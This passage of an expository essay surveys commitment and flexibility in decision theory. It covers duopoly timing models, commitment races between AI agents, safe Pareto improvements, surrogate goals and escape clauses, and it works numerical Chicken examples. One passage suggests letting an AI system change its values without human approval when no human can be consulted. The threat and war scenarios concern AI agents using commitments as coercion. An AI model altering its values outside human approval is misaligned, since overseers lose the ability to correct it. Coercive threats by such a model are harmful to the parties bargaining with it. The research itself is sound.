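Soto's other objection is that some agents may refuse to follow the rule because they can gain by being updateless about logic as well. Giving up this advantage would make sense if he were confident that everyone else would do the same, but he wasn't. The commenter asked why a few such agents would matter, and wanted a realistic example in which being updateless about logic helps. Soto conceded that the mugging itself will be rare but expected bargaining to produce situations with the same structure. If so, a single agent can't work out the daily cost of 4 from its own situation, because that cost depends on how the agents it bargains with have decided to think.

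## What happens to the timing when several agents can commit?

In Amador and colleagues' model, nobody reacts when the saver locks the account. But when an agent bargains with others, they may respond to its policy or fix policies of their own. Economists have studied this problem for competing firms. A firm that commits to its output early can push a rival into producing less, but it must commit before it knows demand.

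Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied a firm that must either commit fully or wait. According to Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, they found that when demand is linear, committing early is better only if uncertainty is not too large.

### Two firms and an uncertain market

Suppose two firms sell the same product, in quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Each earns a margin of 12 + *u* − *q*₁ − *q*₂ per unit, where *u* is +6 in a good market and −6 in a bad one, and the two markets are equally likely.

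If both firms wait to see *u*, each chooses the best output given what the other sells. For firm 1 this is (12 + *u* − *q*₂)/2. Each firm then sells (12 + *u*)/3 units at a margin of (12 + *u*)/3. In a good market, each sells 6 units at a margin of 6 and earns 36. In a bad market, each sells 2 units at a margin of 2 and earns 4. Each firm earns 20 on average.

Now suppose firm 1 alone commits to a fixed quantity *Q* before it knows *u*. Its rival waits and then sells (12 + *u* − *Q*)/2 units, and the profit margin per unit is the same number. Since *u* is zero on average, firm 1 expects to earn *Q*(12 − *Q*)/2, which is highest at *Q* = 6, where it equals 18. Firm 1 earns 36 in a good market, but in a bad one it sells its 6 units for no profit.

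Waiting earns each firm 16 + σ²/9, where σ² is the variance of *u*. This rises with the variance because a firm that waits can sell more when margins are high. The fixed quantity earns 18 for any variance up to 36. Committing early therefore earns more only if σ² is below 18, and here it is 36.

An updateless firm can instead follow the rule of selling (12 + *u*)/2, whatever its rival does. If the rival predicts this, its best reply is to sell (12 + *u*)/4. The margin is then also (12 + *u*)/4, so the updateless firm earns (12 + *u*)²/8, which is 40.5 in a good market and 4.5 in a bad one, for an average of 22.5.

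| What firm 1 does | Profit if *u* = +6 | Profit if *u* = −6 | Average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 36 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Commits to exactly 6 | 36 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Commits to at least 3 | 36 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 19.1 |
| Follows the rule (12 + *u*)/2 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 11.25 |

The rule beats waiting and the fixed quantity at any variance, because the firm adapts to the market without adapting to its rival. If only one firm follows the rule, it faces no trade-off between commitment and flexibility, like a principal whose contract can depend on the state. But if both firms follow it, they sell a total of 12 + *u* units, so the margin is zero in both markets and neither firm earns anything.

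In the third row of the table, Firm 1 makes a milder commitment to sell at least 3 units and stays free to sell more. In a good market it sells 6, as it would have without the promise, and in a bad market the promise makes its rival cut back from 2 units to 1.5. Ruble credits Maggi with a similar general result for firms with uncertain costs. A firm that can commit to part of its output and add more later should always commit to something, as long as the market can't become so bad that nobody would sell in it.

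Partial commitments don't always help, even when only one firm can make them. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, study a leader who can rule out some of her actions before she and a follower act. If her options divide the whole range of actions into separate intervals, she does at least as well as in the worst outcome without commitment, but with other options she can do worse. In one of their examples, she must choose between a narrow band of low outputs and everything outside it. If she picks everything outside, the follower may expect a tiny output from her and produce so much that a tiny output is her best reply. To avoid this, she chooses the band and earns about 0.08, when she would have earned 0.12 with no power to commit. The example also has an equilibrium in which she does earn 0.12, so the harm depends on what the follower expects.

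### When both firms can commit early

Dewit and Leahy's *Fighting over Uncertain Demand* (1999) models two firms that each choose whether to invest before or after learning what demand will be. When uncertainty is low, both invest early and earn less than if both had waited. When uncertainty is high, both wait. At intermediate levels, either outcome is an equilibrium, because each firm wants to do what the other does.

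The two-firm example has the same pattern if each firm must either fix a quantity early or wait, and each knows whether the other has fixed or waited. If both fix their quantities, each sells 4 units and earns 16 on average. A firm that waits while its rival commits to 6 units earns 9 + σ²/4.

| Variance of *u* | Both wait | Commits alone | Waits alone | Both commit | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
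| 9 | 17 | 18 | 11.3 | 16 | Both commit |
| 25 | 18.8 | 18 | 15.3 | 16 | Both commit, or both wait |
| 36 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16 | Both wait |

At a variance of 9, each firm does better by committing whatever the other does, so both commit and each gets 16 instead of the 17 it would get if both waited. A high enough variance would prevent this by making it more valuable to wait. Both firms are sure to wait only when the variance is above 28, because at any lower variance a firm will commit if its rival does.

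Differences between the firms can also prevent a clash. Dewit and Leahy found that the firm with lower costs still commits at levels of uncertainty where its rival waits. If the cost difference is large enough, the middle range of uncertainty has only one equilibrium, in which the lower-cost firm leads and the other follows.

These models have only two dates. Ruble explains that in models where firms can enter a new market at any moment, two equal firms race to enter first. They enter too early, which uses up the profits that made being first worthwhile.

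### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo described a similar race between agents in *The Commitment Races problem*, posted in 2019. The agents care only about the future consequences of their choices. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first can therefore take most of what is at stake. All the agents would be better off if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless resembles making many commitments at once.

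This can go wrong even when the agents aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they calculate fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

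Suppose the two systems have 100 units of a resource to divide, and the first can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the resource in proportion to the most each could gain, which is 50 for the first and 100 for the second, so it gives them 33.3 and 66.7. If the first system insists on 50 and the second on 66.7, their demands exceed the supply by 16.7 units. Each regards the other as a bully, so their resolutions commit them to war.

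Soto tells the story with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Suppose both get 0 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both dare, they crash and get −10 each. Let *s* be the chance that the other driver swerves. Taking the other's act as fixed, daring is worth *s* − 10(1 − *s*) and swerving is worth −(1 − *s*). Daring is better if

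11*s* − 10 > *s* − 1,

that is, if *s* is above 0.9. An agent whose prior puts *s* at 0.95 expects 0.45 from daring and −0.05 from swerving, so it dares. If two agents with this prior meet, they crash.

The danger increases if an agent thinks the other can read its policy. A driver who plans to wait and respond to the other will avoid a crash, but another driver who knows this will dare. If the agent therefore expects −1 from waiting, daring looks better if 11*s* − 10 is above −1, which only requires *s* to be above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Soto points out that thinking about what the other driver will do can have the same effect as watching, since an agent that concludes the other will dare has a reason to swerve. So the agent may commit before thinking further, when its estimate of *s* is least reliable.

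One reader doubted that updateless agents could race, arguing that an agent calculating its decision only discovers what the decision was always going to be, so finishing first makes no difference. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result in advance. While it is still calculating, an agent can believe that its decision will affect what the other decides, and this belief is enough to make an early commitment look attractive.

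Soto left open whether agents who commit rashly would soon die out, because agents who always adapt to others also lose by being exploited. In a large population where a share *d* of agents always dare and the rest wait and respond, suppose that two waiting agents both swerve. Those who always dare average (1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 1 − 11*d*, and the others average −*d*. The two are equal when *d* is 10 per cent. If fewer agents than that always dare, daring does better and spreads. The population settles where everyone averages −0.1, although they would all average 0 if none of them dared.

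### Would capable agents avoid the crash?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose someone demands $6 of a $10 prize from him, and both sides get nothing if Yudkowsky refuses. He considers $5 fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by committing to $6. Likewise, he would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. He expects sufficiently capable agents to find some general version of this policy.

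The proposal is attractive partly because a small disagreement does limited damage. If the other side sincerely believes $6 is fair, the two lose the prize about one time in six, but they don't go to war.

A commenter under Soto's essay suggested the equivalent for Chicken. An agent that learns that the other driver has committed to daring should sometimes dare as well, often enough to make the other regret the commitment. If it dares with probability *p*, the other driver gets 1 − 11*p* on average, which falls below 0 once *p* is above 1/11. The policy also hurts the agent, which averages −1 − 9*p* (about −1.82 at *p* = 1/11) instead of the −1 it would get by swerving. Like paying in counterfactual mugging, the policy looks bad once the agent has seen what happened and can only be justified by what it achieves in other cases.

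Suppose every driver would dare against an agent that always gives in, so that giving in is worth −1. Suppose also that the policy of sometimes daring makes every driver swerve except a share *k*, who dare regardless. The policy is then worth −1.82*k*, which is better than giving in if *k* is below 55 per cent. Before it meets the others, an agent therefore needs some idea of how many will ignore its policy.

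Soto objected that Yudkowsky's method assumes the other side will respond to incentives. The other side may instead have planned to punish anybody whose idea of fairness differs from its own, hoping to make them change it. Yudkowsky replied that he would simply refuse its demands, and that no degree of sophistication on its part would change this. An agent that refuses still loses its share of the prize, however. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could refuse in this way, but saw no reason to expect that most would, since how they resolve the conflict depends on their early beliefs.

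Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational, but was less sure that the AI systems people build will start out that way. They might learn the textbook advice to best-respond to whatever an opponent does, and get caught in a race before they could replace it with something better. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky then said that he had been describing properties a solution must have, and didn't know how to solve the underlying problem either.

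### Committing with a blindfold on

A commitment can't influence someone who never learns of it. In Chicken, throwing out your steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver is blindfolded. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, uses this idea to argue that superintelligent agents are under no real time pressure. An agent must settle its commitments before it simulates the others and learns theirs, but it can choose when to simulate them and think for as long as it likes beforehand. Its only other deadline comes when its reasoning grows too large for anyone else to simulate.

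Two agents that commit blindly may still make incompatible demands, so the essay proposes penalties that keep the damage in proportion. In its example, two sides divide a pie and each commits to taking 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with *x* per cent, then

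*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

so *x* is 47. The extra penalty is there to discourage bluffing. Without it, a side that demanded 70 per cent would do no worse against a firm opponent than one that demanded 51, and would do much better against a timid one.

If both sides demand *D* per cent and use the same kind of penalty, each keeps 200 − 3*D*.

| Each side demands | Each side keeps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
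| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 66.7% | 0% |

Both sides lose three points for each point of excess demand, so the method works well for agents who can guess each other's demands to within a point or two. The essay assumes that superintelligent agents can. Two sides that disagreed as much as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky systems do would lose much more.

Within days, the essay's author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, saying that it will give in to an opponent that committed unconditionally without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception can't encourage an opponent that doesn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, an opponent again gains by committing early and in ignorance, so agents again have a reason to race to commit. The author still thought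 that the penalties would keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but no longer thought that agents could easily resist each other's influence by refusing to look.

### Commitments that take effect later

A protocol called Boomerang would let agents commit quickly but give them time to withdraw a bad commitment. It needs a shared register, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, to record when each agent publishes a commitment. No commitment becomes binding until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals the decision only afterwards. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's, but only if its own commitment becomes binding after the other's.

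Suppose the period is one minute. Alice publishes a commitment to dare one second after the start, and Bob, who hasn't seen it, publishes the same commitment a second later. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers", but Alice can't make her decision depend on Bob's. She keeps her commitment and Bob swerves, so they get 1 and −1 instead of −10 each. Another rule lets Bob offer Alice a deal that is better for both, such as stopping both cars and paying her a little, and lets her withdraw on condition that he follows through.

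Being first is still an advantage under the protocol, so agents still race to commit, but losing the race is less dangerous. The protocol also depends on agents not committing themselves elsewhere, which its proposer considers the hardest part. For instance, an agent might hire a trusted intermediary to submit its sealed decision, which would convince the others too early that it won't withdraw. Updateless agents pose a deeper problem. If others predict an updateless agent's policy by reading its program, the policy influences them without appearing in the register, so no waiting period applies to it.

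The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, raises a related problem in its April 2026 research agenda. Suppose two AI systems can each build a successor bound to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, which would seem safer. But a system known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer an unconditional demand.

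### Making the crash less costly

The agenda therefore focuses on *safe Pareto improvements*, an idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The parties keep their original demands and agree only to make failed negotiations less harmful, so they don't have to agree on what is fair.

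In Chicken, the drivers might agree to replace their cars with padded ones, so that a crash has a payoff of −3 instead of −10. Two optimists who were going to crash anyway each gain 7. But the drivers must keep acting as if the payoff were still −10. If they recalculate, daring becomes worthwhile when *s* − 3(1 − *s*) is greater than −(1 − *s*), which only requires *s* to be above two thirds.

The effect is clearest in the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each daring just often enough to make the other indifferent between daring and swerving.

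| | Chance that each driver dares | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash costs 10 | 10% | 1% | −0.10 |
| Crash costs 3, same behaviour | 10% | 1% | −0.03 |
| Crash costs 3, drivers recalculate | 33% | 11% | −0.33 |

The padding helps both drivers if their behaviour stays the same, but if they respond to it, they crash so much more often that both are worse off than they were without it.

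*Surrogate goals*, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, apply the idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that holds an asset for its owner. Alice might threaten to harm the owner unless the agent hands the asset over. The owner therefore gives the agent an additional goal of preventing some other act that does the owner no real harm, and makes the agent care equally about preventing both acts. Alice can now threaten the harmless act and expect the same response. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing that matters. The owner can give her a reason to switch by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the harmless act. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make her worse off, and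 the owner doesn't need to judge who has the stronger bargaining position.

A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent that already has the goal will treat threats against it as real losses, and so has no reason to raise its demands. If the owner sets the demands before the agent adopts the goal, knowing that later threats will target something harmless, the owner has little reason to keep the demands low. The other side can foresee this and refuse to take part. An agent that postpones every commitment until it understands bargaining better could therefore still make its commitments in the wrong order.

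The agenda leaves several questions about timing open. In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose the same safe improvement for its own benefit, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Chicken with the original payoffs, this would mean replacing the crash with something no worse than −1 for either driver. The Center wants to know whether similar results hold when one agent moves before the other. If the second agent has less power to bring about such an agreement, waiting too long could rule it out. The Center also warns that efforts to prevent hasty commitments might delay the ones that would support an agreement. In November, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continued the research on where these methods can be used.

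Agents can also lose the opportunity because of a rule made for another purpose. In an example from the agenda, developers forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, to keep it from becoming dangerous. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval, the system can't adopt a surrogate goal when it most needs one. The developers could have avoided this at little risk by letting the system adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult a human.

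## Can an escape clause give flexibility back?

An exception for an AI system that can't consult a human is an *escape clause*, the part of a rule that defines when the rule stops applying. Economists have studied escape clauses for central banks, government budgets and exchange rates, where a strict rule works well in ordinary years but badly in a crisis.

### Overriding a central bank

A government that controls its own central bank is tempted to raise output with surprise inflation. It can guard against this temptation by appointing a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Average inflation then falls, but the banker does too little to support output after a bad shock. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government override the banker if it accepts a penalty for doing so.

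Suppose that after a shock of size *u* the government wants inflation of *u*/2 per cent and the banker wants only *u*/4 per cent. Suppose too that an override is as bad for the government as missing its preferred inflation rate by one percentage point. After a shock of 2, the banker's choice is half a point too low for the government, which is too small a gap to justify an override. After a shock of 8, the government wants 4 per cent and the banker would like 2, so the government would step in. The banker foresees this and chooses 3 per cent, just enough to prevent an override. The government gets a stronger response to the severe shock without having to override the banker.

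The government's loss from overriding the banker determines how severe a shock must be before it does so. In the example, the banker acts independently for shocks up to 4. If the loss were equivalent to half a point, the limit would be 2. If the government lost nothing by overriding, the banker would always have to do what the government wanted, and the temptation to inflate would return. Lohmann showed that a government that can choose both the banker's dislike of inflation and the size of this loss does better than one that appoints an independent banker, whether that banker shares the public's preferences or is more conservative. New Zealand's government can override its Reserve Bank in an economic crisis, and the UK Treasury can instruct the Bank of England in extreme economic circumstances.

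### Paying to check an excuse

An exception can also depend on evidence. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) returns to the principal and her biased delegate, but lets her pay for an audit that reveals the true state. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a *threshold with an escape clause*. The delegate may choose anything up to a limit. If the state is far enough above the limit, he can ask for an audit and get the decision the principal would have made herself.

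The earlier delegation example shows how this works. The state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the delegate wants a decision 0.2 above it. Suppose an audit costs the principal φ and the delegate nothing, and that he asks for one whenever the state is above *t*. In the remaining states, the principal has the original problem on a shorter range. If *t* is at most 0.4, the delegate would always choose the cap, so she may as well fix the decision at *t*/2. Her average loss is then

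*t*³/12 + φ(1 − *t*),

which is lowest at *t* = 2√φ. Once an audit costs more than 0.04, which is the square of the bias, no rule of this kind improves on the ordinary cap.

| Cost of an audit | States in which the delegate asks for one | Decision in the other states | Average loss, including audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | Above 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | Above 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 0.0225 | Above 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
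| More than 0.04 | None | Anything up to 0.8 | 0.029 |

The exception allows the principal to set a much stricter cap when she doesn't audit. Without audits, her cap has to be 0.8 to leave the delegate enough flexibility in high states. If an audit costs 0.01, she can hold an unaudited delegate to 0.10. In a state of 0.15 he would like 0.35, but an audit would reveal the true state and she could punish him for asking, so he accepts 0.10. Halac and Yared also prove that auditing every state is never optimal, however little an audit costs.

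When audits are more expensive, the principal may prefer to audit only the intermediate states. This saves the cost of auditing the highest states, but she must then let the delegate choose large decisions without an audit. To keep him from choosing one in an intermediate state, she has to set their minimum size higher than even he would like. She must therefore commit to allowing decisions she knows are wasteful. If she can't, the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever any auditing is worthwhile.

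*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016, working paper) gives real examples of escape clauses. Since 2010, Germany's budget rule has allowed extra borrowing after natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, but parliament must approve both the exception and a repayment plan. Many pension plans waive the penalty for early withdrawal in documented special circumstances, much as the saver's account could accept a hospital invoice as proof of need.

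### When expecting the exception brings it on

Expecting a devaluation can make it more likely, whereas expecting the government to borrow after a natural disaster doesn't make the disaster more likely. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, showed this for a government that promises a fixed exchange rate and suffers politically if it breaks the promise. Workers agree on wages one period ahead. A devaluation raises prices, so workers who expect one ask for higher wages. If the government then doesn't devalue, wages are too high and firms hire fewer people, which gives the government a stronger reason to devalue.

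In one of Obstfeld's examples, the government devalues when three numbers add up to more than about 3.4 per cent: the average devaluation that workers expected, a permanent gap of 1.5 per cent that the government would like to close, and the current shock to employment. If workers expect little devaluation, only a large shock brings the total to 3.4, so devaluations are rare and the workers' expectation is correct. A higher expectation can also be correct, because a smaller shock is then enough and devaluations happen more often.

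| Outcome | Devaluation workers expect, on average | Shock needed | Chance of a devaluation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause works as intended | 0.48% | 1.44% | 13.5% | 190% |
| Clause triggers itself | 1.75% | 0.17% | 44.6% | 265% |
| Permanently fixed rate | 0 | – | 0 | 216% |

The last column shows how much larger typical shocks would have to be to leave a government with perfect commitment equally badly off. The clause improves on a fixed rate only if it works as intended, and the same political cost of devaluing can produce either that outcome or the bad one. On these figures, a permanently fixed rate is better if the chance of the bad outcome is above about 32 per cent.

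A government that is less willing to accommodate shocks doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In another of Obstfeld's examples, such a government has a loss of 87 per cent if the clause works, compared with 100 per cent under a fixed rate, but two worse outcomes are also possible, with losses of 240 and 329 per cent. He found a single outcome only when the permanent gap was also small, and in that case the clause was better than either a fixed rate or no rule. Setting the right political cost also requires detailed knowledge of the economy, which governments don't have.

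In *The Logic of Currency Crises*, Obstfeld later applied the same circular reasoning to speculators, who can cause a crisis that need not have happened. *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* replies that such cases may be less common than the models suggest, because expectations alone determine less of the outcome when people know that the economy will or might deteriorate. An escape clause can also make expectations more stable. If people know that a government is ready to switch to a different rule when the economy leaves a certain range, they may never form the expectations that would push it out of that range.

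### A clause for what nobody thought of

An ideal updateless agent needs an exception for awareness growth, as when a player learns halfway through a board game of a rule nobody had mentioned. It doesn't need one for a severe shock, because its policy already specifies what to do after every shock in its prior.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and a co-author, 2023) describes two ways to respond. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its policy. This keeps its behaviour consistent, but the policy may be poor, or may require a move that the new rule makes impossible. An *open-minded* agent forms a new prior that includes the discovery, using the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with. From then on, it follows the policy that would have been best from the beginning under that prior. It can only choose among policies that fit what it has already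 done.

Open-mindedness resembles Woodford's advice to a central bank that revises its model of the economy. A commenter compared it with a theory from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences*, in which an agent works out its initial probabilities and follows the plan that was best according to them. In both cases the agent takes account of the discovery but keeps its earlier viewpoint.

The clause doesn't excuse an agent from paying in counterfactual mugging. The agent always knew that the coin might land Heads, so seeing Heads doesn't add a possibility to its prior. Learning that an outcome has occurred is ordinary updating, which an open-minded agent still doesn't use to choose its policy.

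### Alice and the predictor who always dares

The main example is a game of Chicken in which only one side has to commit. A predictor moves first, knowing how Alice will reply to each move. She gets 1 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 1. She should therefore choose the second policy, even though it would get her −10 if he dared.

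Now suppose there is a probability *q* that the predictor is of a type that dares whatever Alice's policy is. He might enjoy crashing, or he might have misread her. If she holds firm, she gets 1 from an ordinary predictor and −10 from this one, which averages

(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*.

If she yields, both types dare and she gets −1. Yielding is better when 1 − 11*q* is below −1, that is, when *q* is above 2/11 (about 18 per cent).

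An updateless Alice who puts *q* at 10 per cent holds firm, because holding firm averages −0.1 and yielding would give her −1. If she meets the stubborn type, she crashes. She accepts this risk to make the ordinary types swerve.

In the version that tests the escape clause, Alice starts the game without having thought of the stubborn type. She is certain that the predictor will swerve if she holds firm. He dares, and it occurs to her only then that some predictors might always dare. If she decides she should have given this type a probability of one half, holding firm had an expected value of −4.5 at the start of the game, so she swerves and gets −1.

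An ordinary predictor can foresee this. He dares so that Alice will think of the stubborn type, because he knows she will then yield. If she had never thought of that type, she would have held firm and he would have swerved.

### Two versions of open-mindedness

*Open-minded updatelessness* calls an agent *exploitable* when an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have under its old policy. The proposal comes in two versions because avoiding exploitation can conflict with choosing the best policy under the revised prior.

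The *ex-ante optimal* version always follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. The *unexploitable* version does the same unless that would make the agent exploitable, in which case it sticks to a policy it accepted before the discovery.

| Alice's version | Against an ordinary predictor | Against one who always dares | Average if *q* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
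| Unexploitable | +1 | −10 | −4.5 |

Macé, Clifton and their co-author prefer the ex-ante optimal version. By switching to the yielding policy, Alice gives up 2 points against an ordinary predictor and saves 9 against a stubborn one. If she believes the two types were equally likely from the start, switching is worthwhile, and refusing to switch merely to avoid being exploited would go against her own judgement. She would have made the same choice if she had known about both types all along, and ordinary predictors would have exploited her then too.

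Kokotajlo objected that agents could still race to commit to outrageous strategies, because others who discovered those strategies would add them to their priors and give in. He asked why this was less objectionable than the ordinary case, in which someone receives threats because they give in to them. A coauthor of the proposal replied that other agents gain an incentive only to make you aware of things you would have wanted to know at the outset.

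The answer works if Alice's revised prior doesn't depend on how she came to think of the stubborn type. A dare can then remind her that such predictors exist, but can't make them seem more common than she should have believed before the game. If she puts *q* at 10 per cent, she will still hold firm, and an ordinary predictor has nothing to gain by reminding her. But people often overrate a danger they have just noticed. If Alice does this, a predictor can make her more afraid than any reasonable prior would justify.

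Some predictors may also turn themselves into the stubborn type. A commenter pointed out that a predictor who always dares is no different from an ordinary one who managed to commit first. This could produce the same kind of circularity as in Obstfeld's model, with Alice's prior depending partly on what predictors expect from people with her prior. Suppose predictors decide whether to commit before they meet Alice, based on what people like her usually do. If such people yield, committing is safe, so many predictors do it and a high *q* is correct. If they hold firm, committing leads to crashes, so few predictors do it and a low *q* is correct.

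### How much weight should a new possibility get?

Alice's best policy in the example depends on *q*, but open-mindedness doesn't determine its value. If she divides the probability equally between two types, ordinary and stubborn, *q* is one half. If she instead distinguishes five kinds of ordinary predictor, all of whom respond to her policy in the same way, and divides the probability equally among all six types, *q* is one sixth. This is below 2/11, so she should now hold firm, although the game hasn't changed.

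Karni and Vierø, among others, have developed *reverse Bayesianism*, a popular proposal in philosophy and economics. It requires an agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities when a new one appears. Suppose Alice believed that 80 per cent of predictors were ordinary and 20 per cent always swerved. If she then gives 10 per cent to predictors who always dare, the other two types get 72 and 18 per cent, still in a ratio of four to one.

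The rule doesn't determine how much weight to take from the old possibilities, so Alice can't use it to decide whether *q* should be above 2/11. It does require her to keep the ratio between them the same, but Mahtani, and Steele and Stefánsson, object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If Alice learns that some predictors always dare, for example, she may realise that those who always swerve would usually lose to them and might have become rare. She would then have good reason to change the ratio of four to one.

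*Open-minded updatelessness* suggests that an agent should instead have general principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities, and apply them each time its awareness grows. For example, the agent might favour simple hypotheses, or consider what sort of evolution could have produced predictors who like to crash. Applying such principles exactly will often take too much computing. The agent also risks conceiving of something like Demski's lizards and giving it enough weight to control everything the agent does.

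The clause is even harder to apply to discoveries in mathematics. Someone defending the proposal against Kokotajlo's doubts imagined an agent that thinks of a mathematical statement and learns its proof at the same moment. To apply the clause, the agent would have to decide how likely the statement would have seemed before the proof, and nobody has a good theory of such probabilities. The defender admitted this but answered that every decision theory that uses a prior over mathematical statements has the same problem. That is true, but an open-minded agent has to reconstruct a prior it never held, while an agent that had already thought of the statement may at least have a record of the probability it assigned.

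### What the economists can price and Alice cannot

Lohmann's government can set a sensible penalty for an override because it knows which shocks may occur and how likely they are. Suppose Alice tried to do the same by agreeing, before the game, to a penalty *K* for swerving after a dare. When she later thinks of the stubborn type, swerving is worth −1 − *K*, so she swerves only if *q* is above (2 + *K*)/11. This threshold is 2/11 with no penalty and one half with a penalty of 3.5.

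To choose *K* well, Alice would need to weigh the ordinary predictors it deters against the crashes it causes. But before the game, she knows of no predictor who would dare against a firm policy, so she expects never to incur the penalty, and even a huge one seems harmless. An agent that designs its escape clause from its original prior will therefore set the penalty too high, or see no point in having a clause.

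Alice could allow for having overlooked something. A commenter thought that an agent that knows its model is imperfect should be somewhat cautious from the start, and one of the proposal's authors agreed that a catch-all hypothesis could prevent some bad commitments. For example, Alice might assign a 20 per cent probability to "the predictor is of some kind I haven't thought of" and assume the worst about how he would respond. But she has to guess both the probability and the payoffs. And if the predictor turns out to be one who always dares, a kind she hadn't thought of, she still has to choose between the original prior and a revised one.

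Halac and Yared's audits would help her more. Suppose that after seeing a dare, Alice can give up 0.5 of her payoff to find out which type she faces. Her policy is to check, then yield to the stubborn type and hold firm against an ordinary one. An ordinary predictor who dared would be found out and crash, so he swerves, and she gets 1 without having to check. Against the stubborn type, she checks and yields, which gives her −1.5. If the types are equally likely, the policy averages −0.25, compared with −1 for yielding without a check and −4.5 for holding firm.

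An audit needs a definite question, though, that someone can answer before Alice has to move. The German parliament can see whether there has been a flood. But an agent in a negotiation might need to find out whether the other side sincerely holds an idea of fairness that the agent has only just heard of. For example, an agent that knew only the Nash solution might meet one that insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky. An audit also doesn't protect Alice from a predictor who has deliberately made himself stubborn, since the audit will correctly show that he won't swerve.

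### Does the trade-off remain?

Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to find partial commitments that look beneficial given what people now know about game theory. That knowledge is itself a prior, and it may be missing something important. He doesn't think open-mindedness removes the conflict between learning and commitment, though he acknowledges that others expect more from the proposal.

One participant in the discussion under Soto's essay defended open-mindedness as a standard for judging policies. Under this standard, an agent should stop being open-minded if it knows a specific and likely enough reason why remaining so would hurt it, such as that others will punish it. If it knows of no such reason, assuming that one exists would be arbitrary. The standard is therefore consistent, but an agent that follows it can still be exploited in ways it hasn't yet imagined.

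An open-minded agent would also want to become closed-minded in some circumstances. Reconsidering might take too much computing power, or the agent might fear that its later self will acquire beliefs it now rejects. A closed-minded policy might also be a more effective commitment because others can simulate it more easily. For example, if a predictor can work out Alice's reply to a dare but not what she might think of afterwards, a policy of ignoring new thoughts will influence the predictor more.

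Macé, Clifton and their co-author worried mainly that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of important possibilities. An open-minded system could correct such a mistake only while the better policy was still available. If Alice throws out her steering wheel before thinking of the stubborn type, she can later see that yielding would have been better, but she can no longer swerve.
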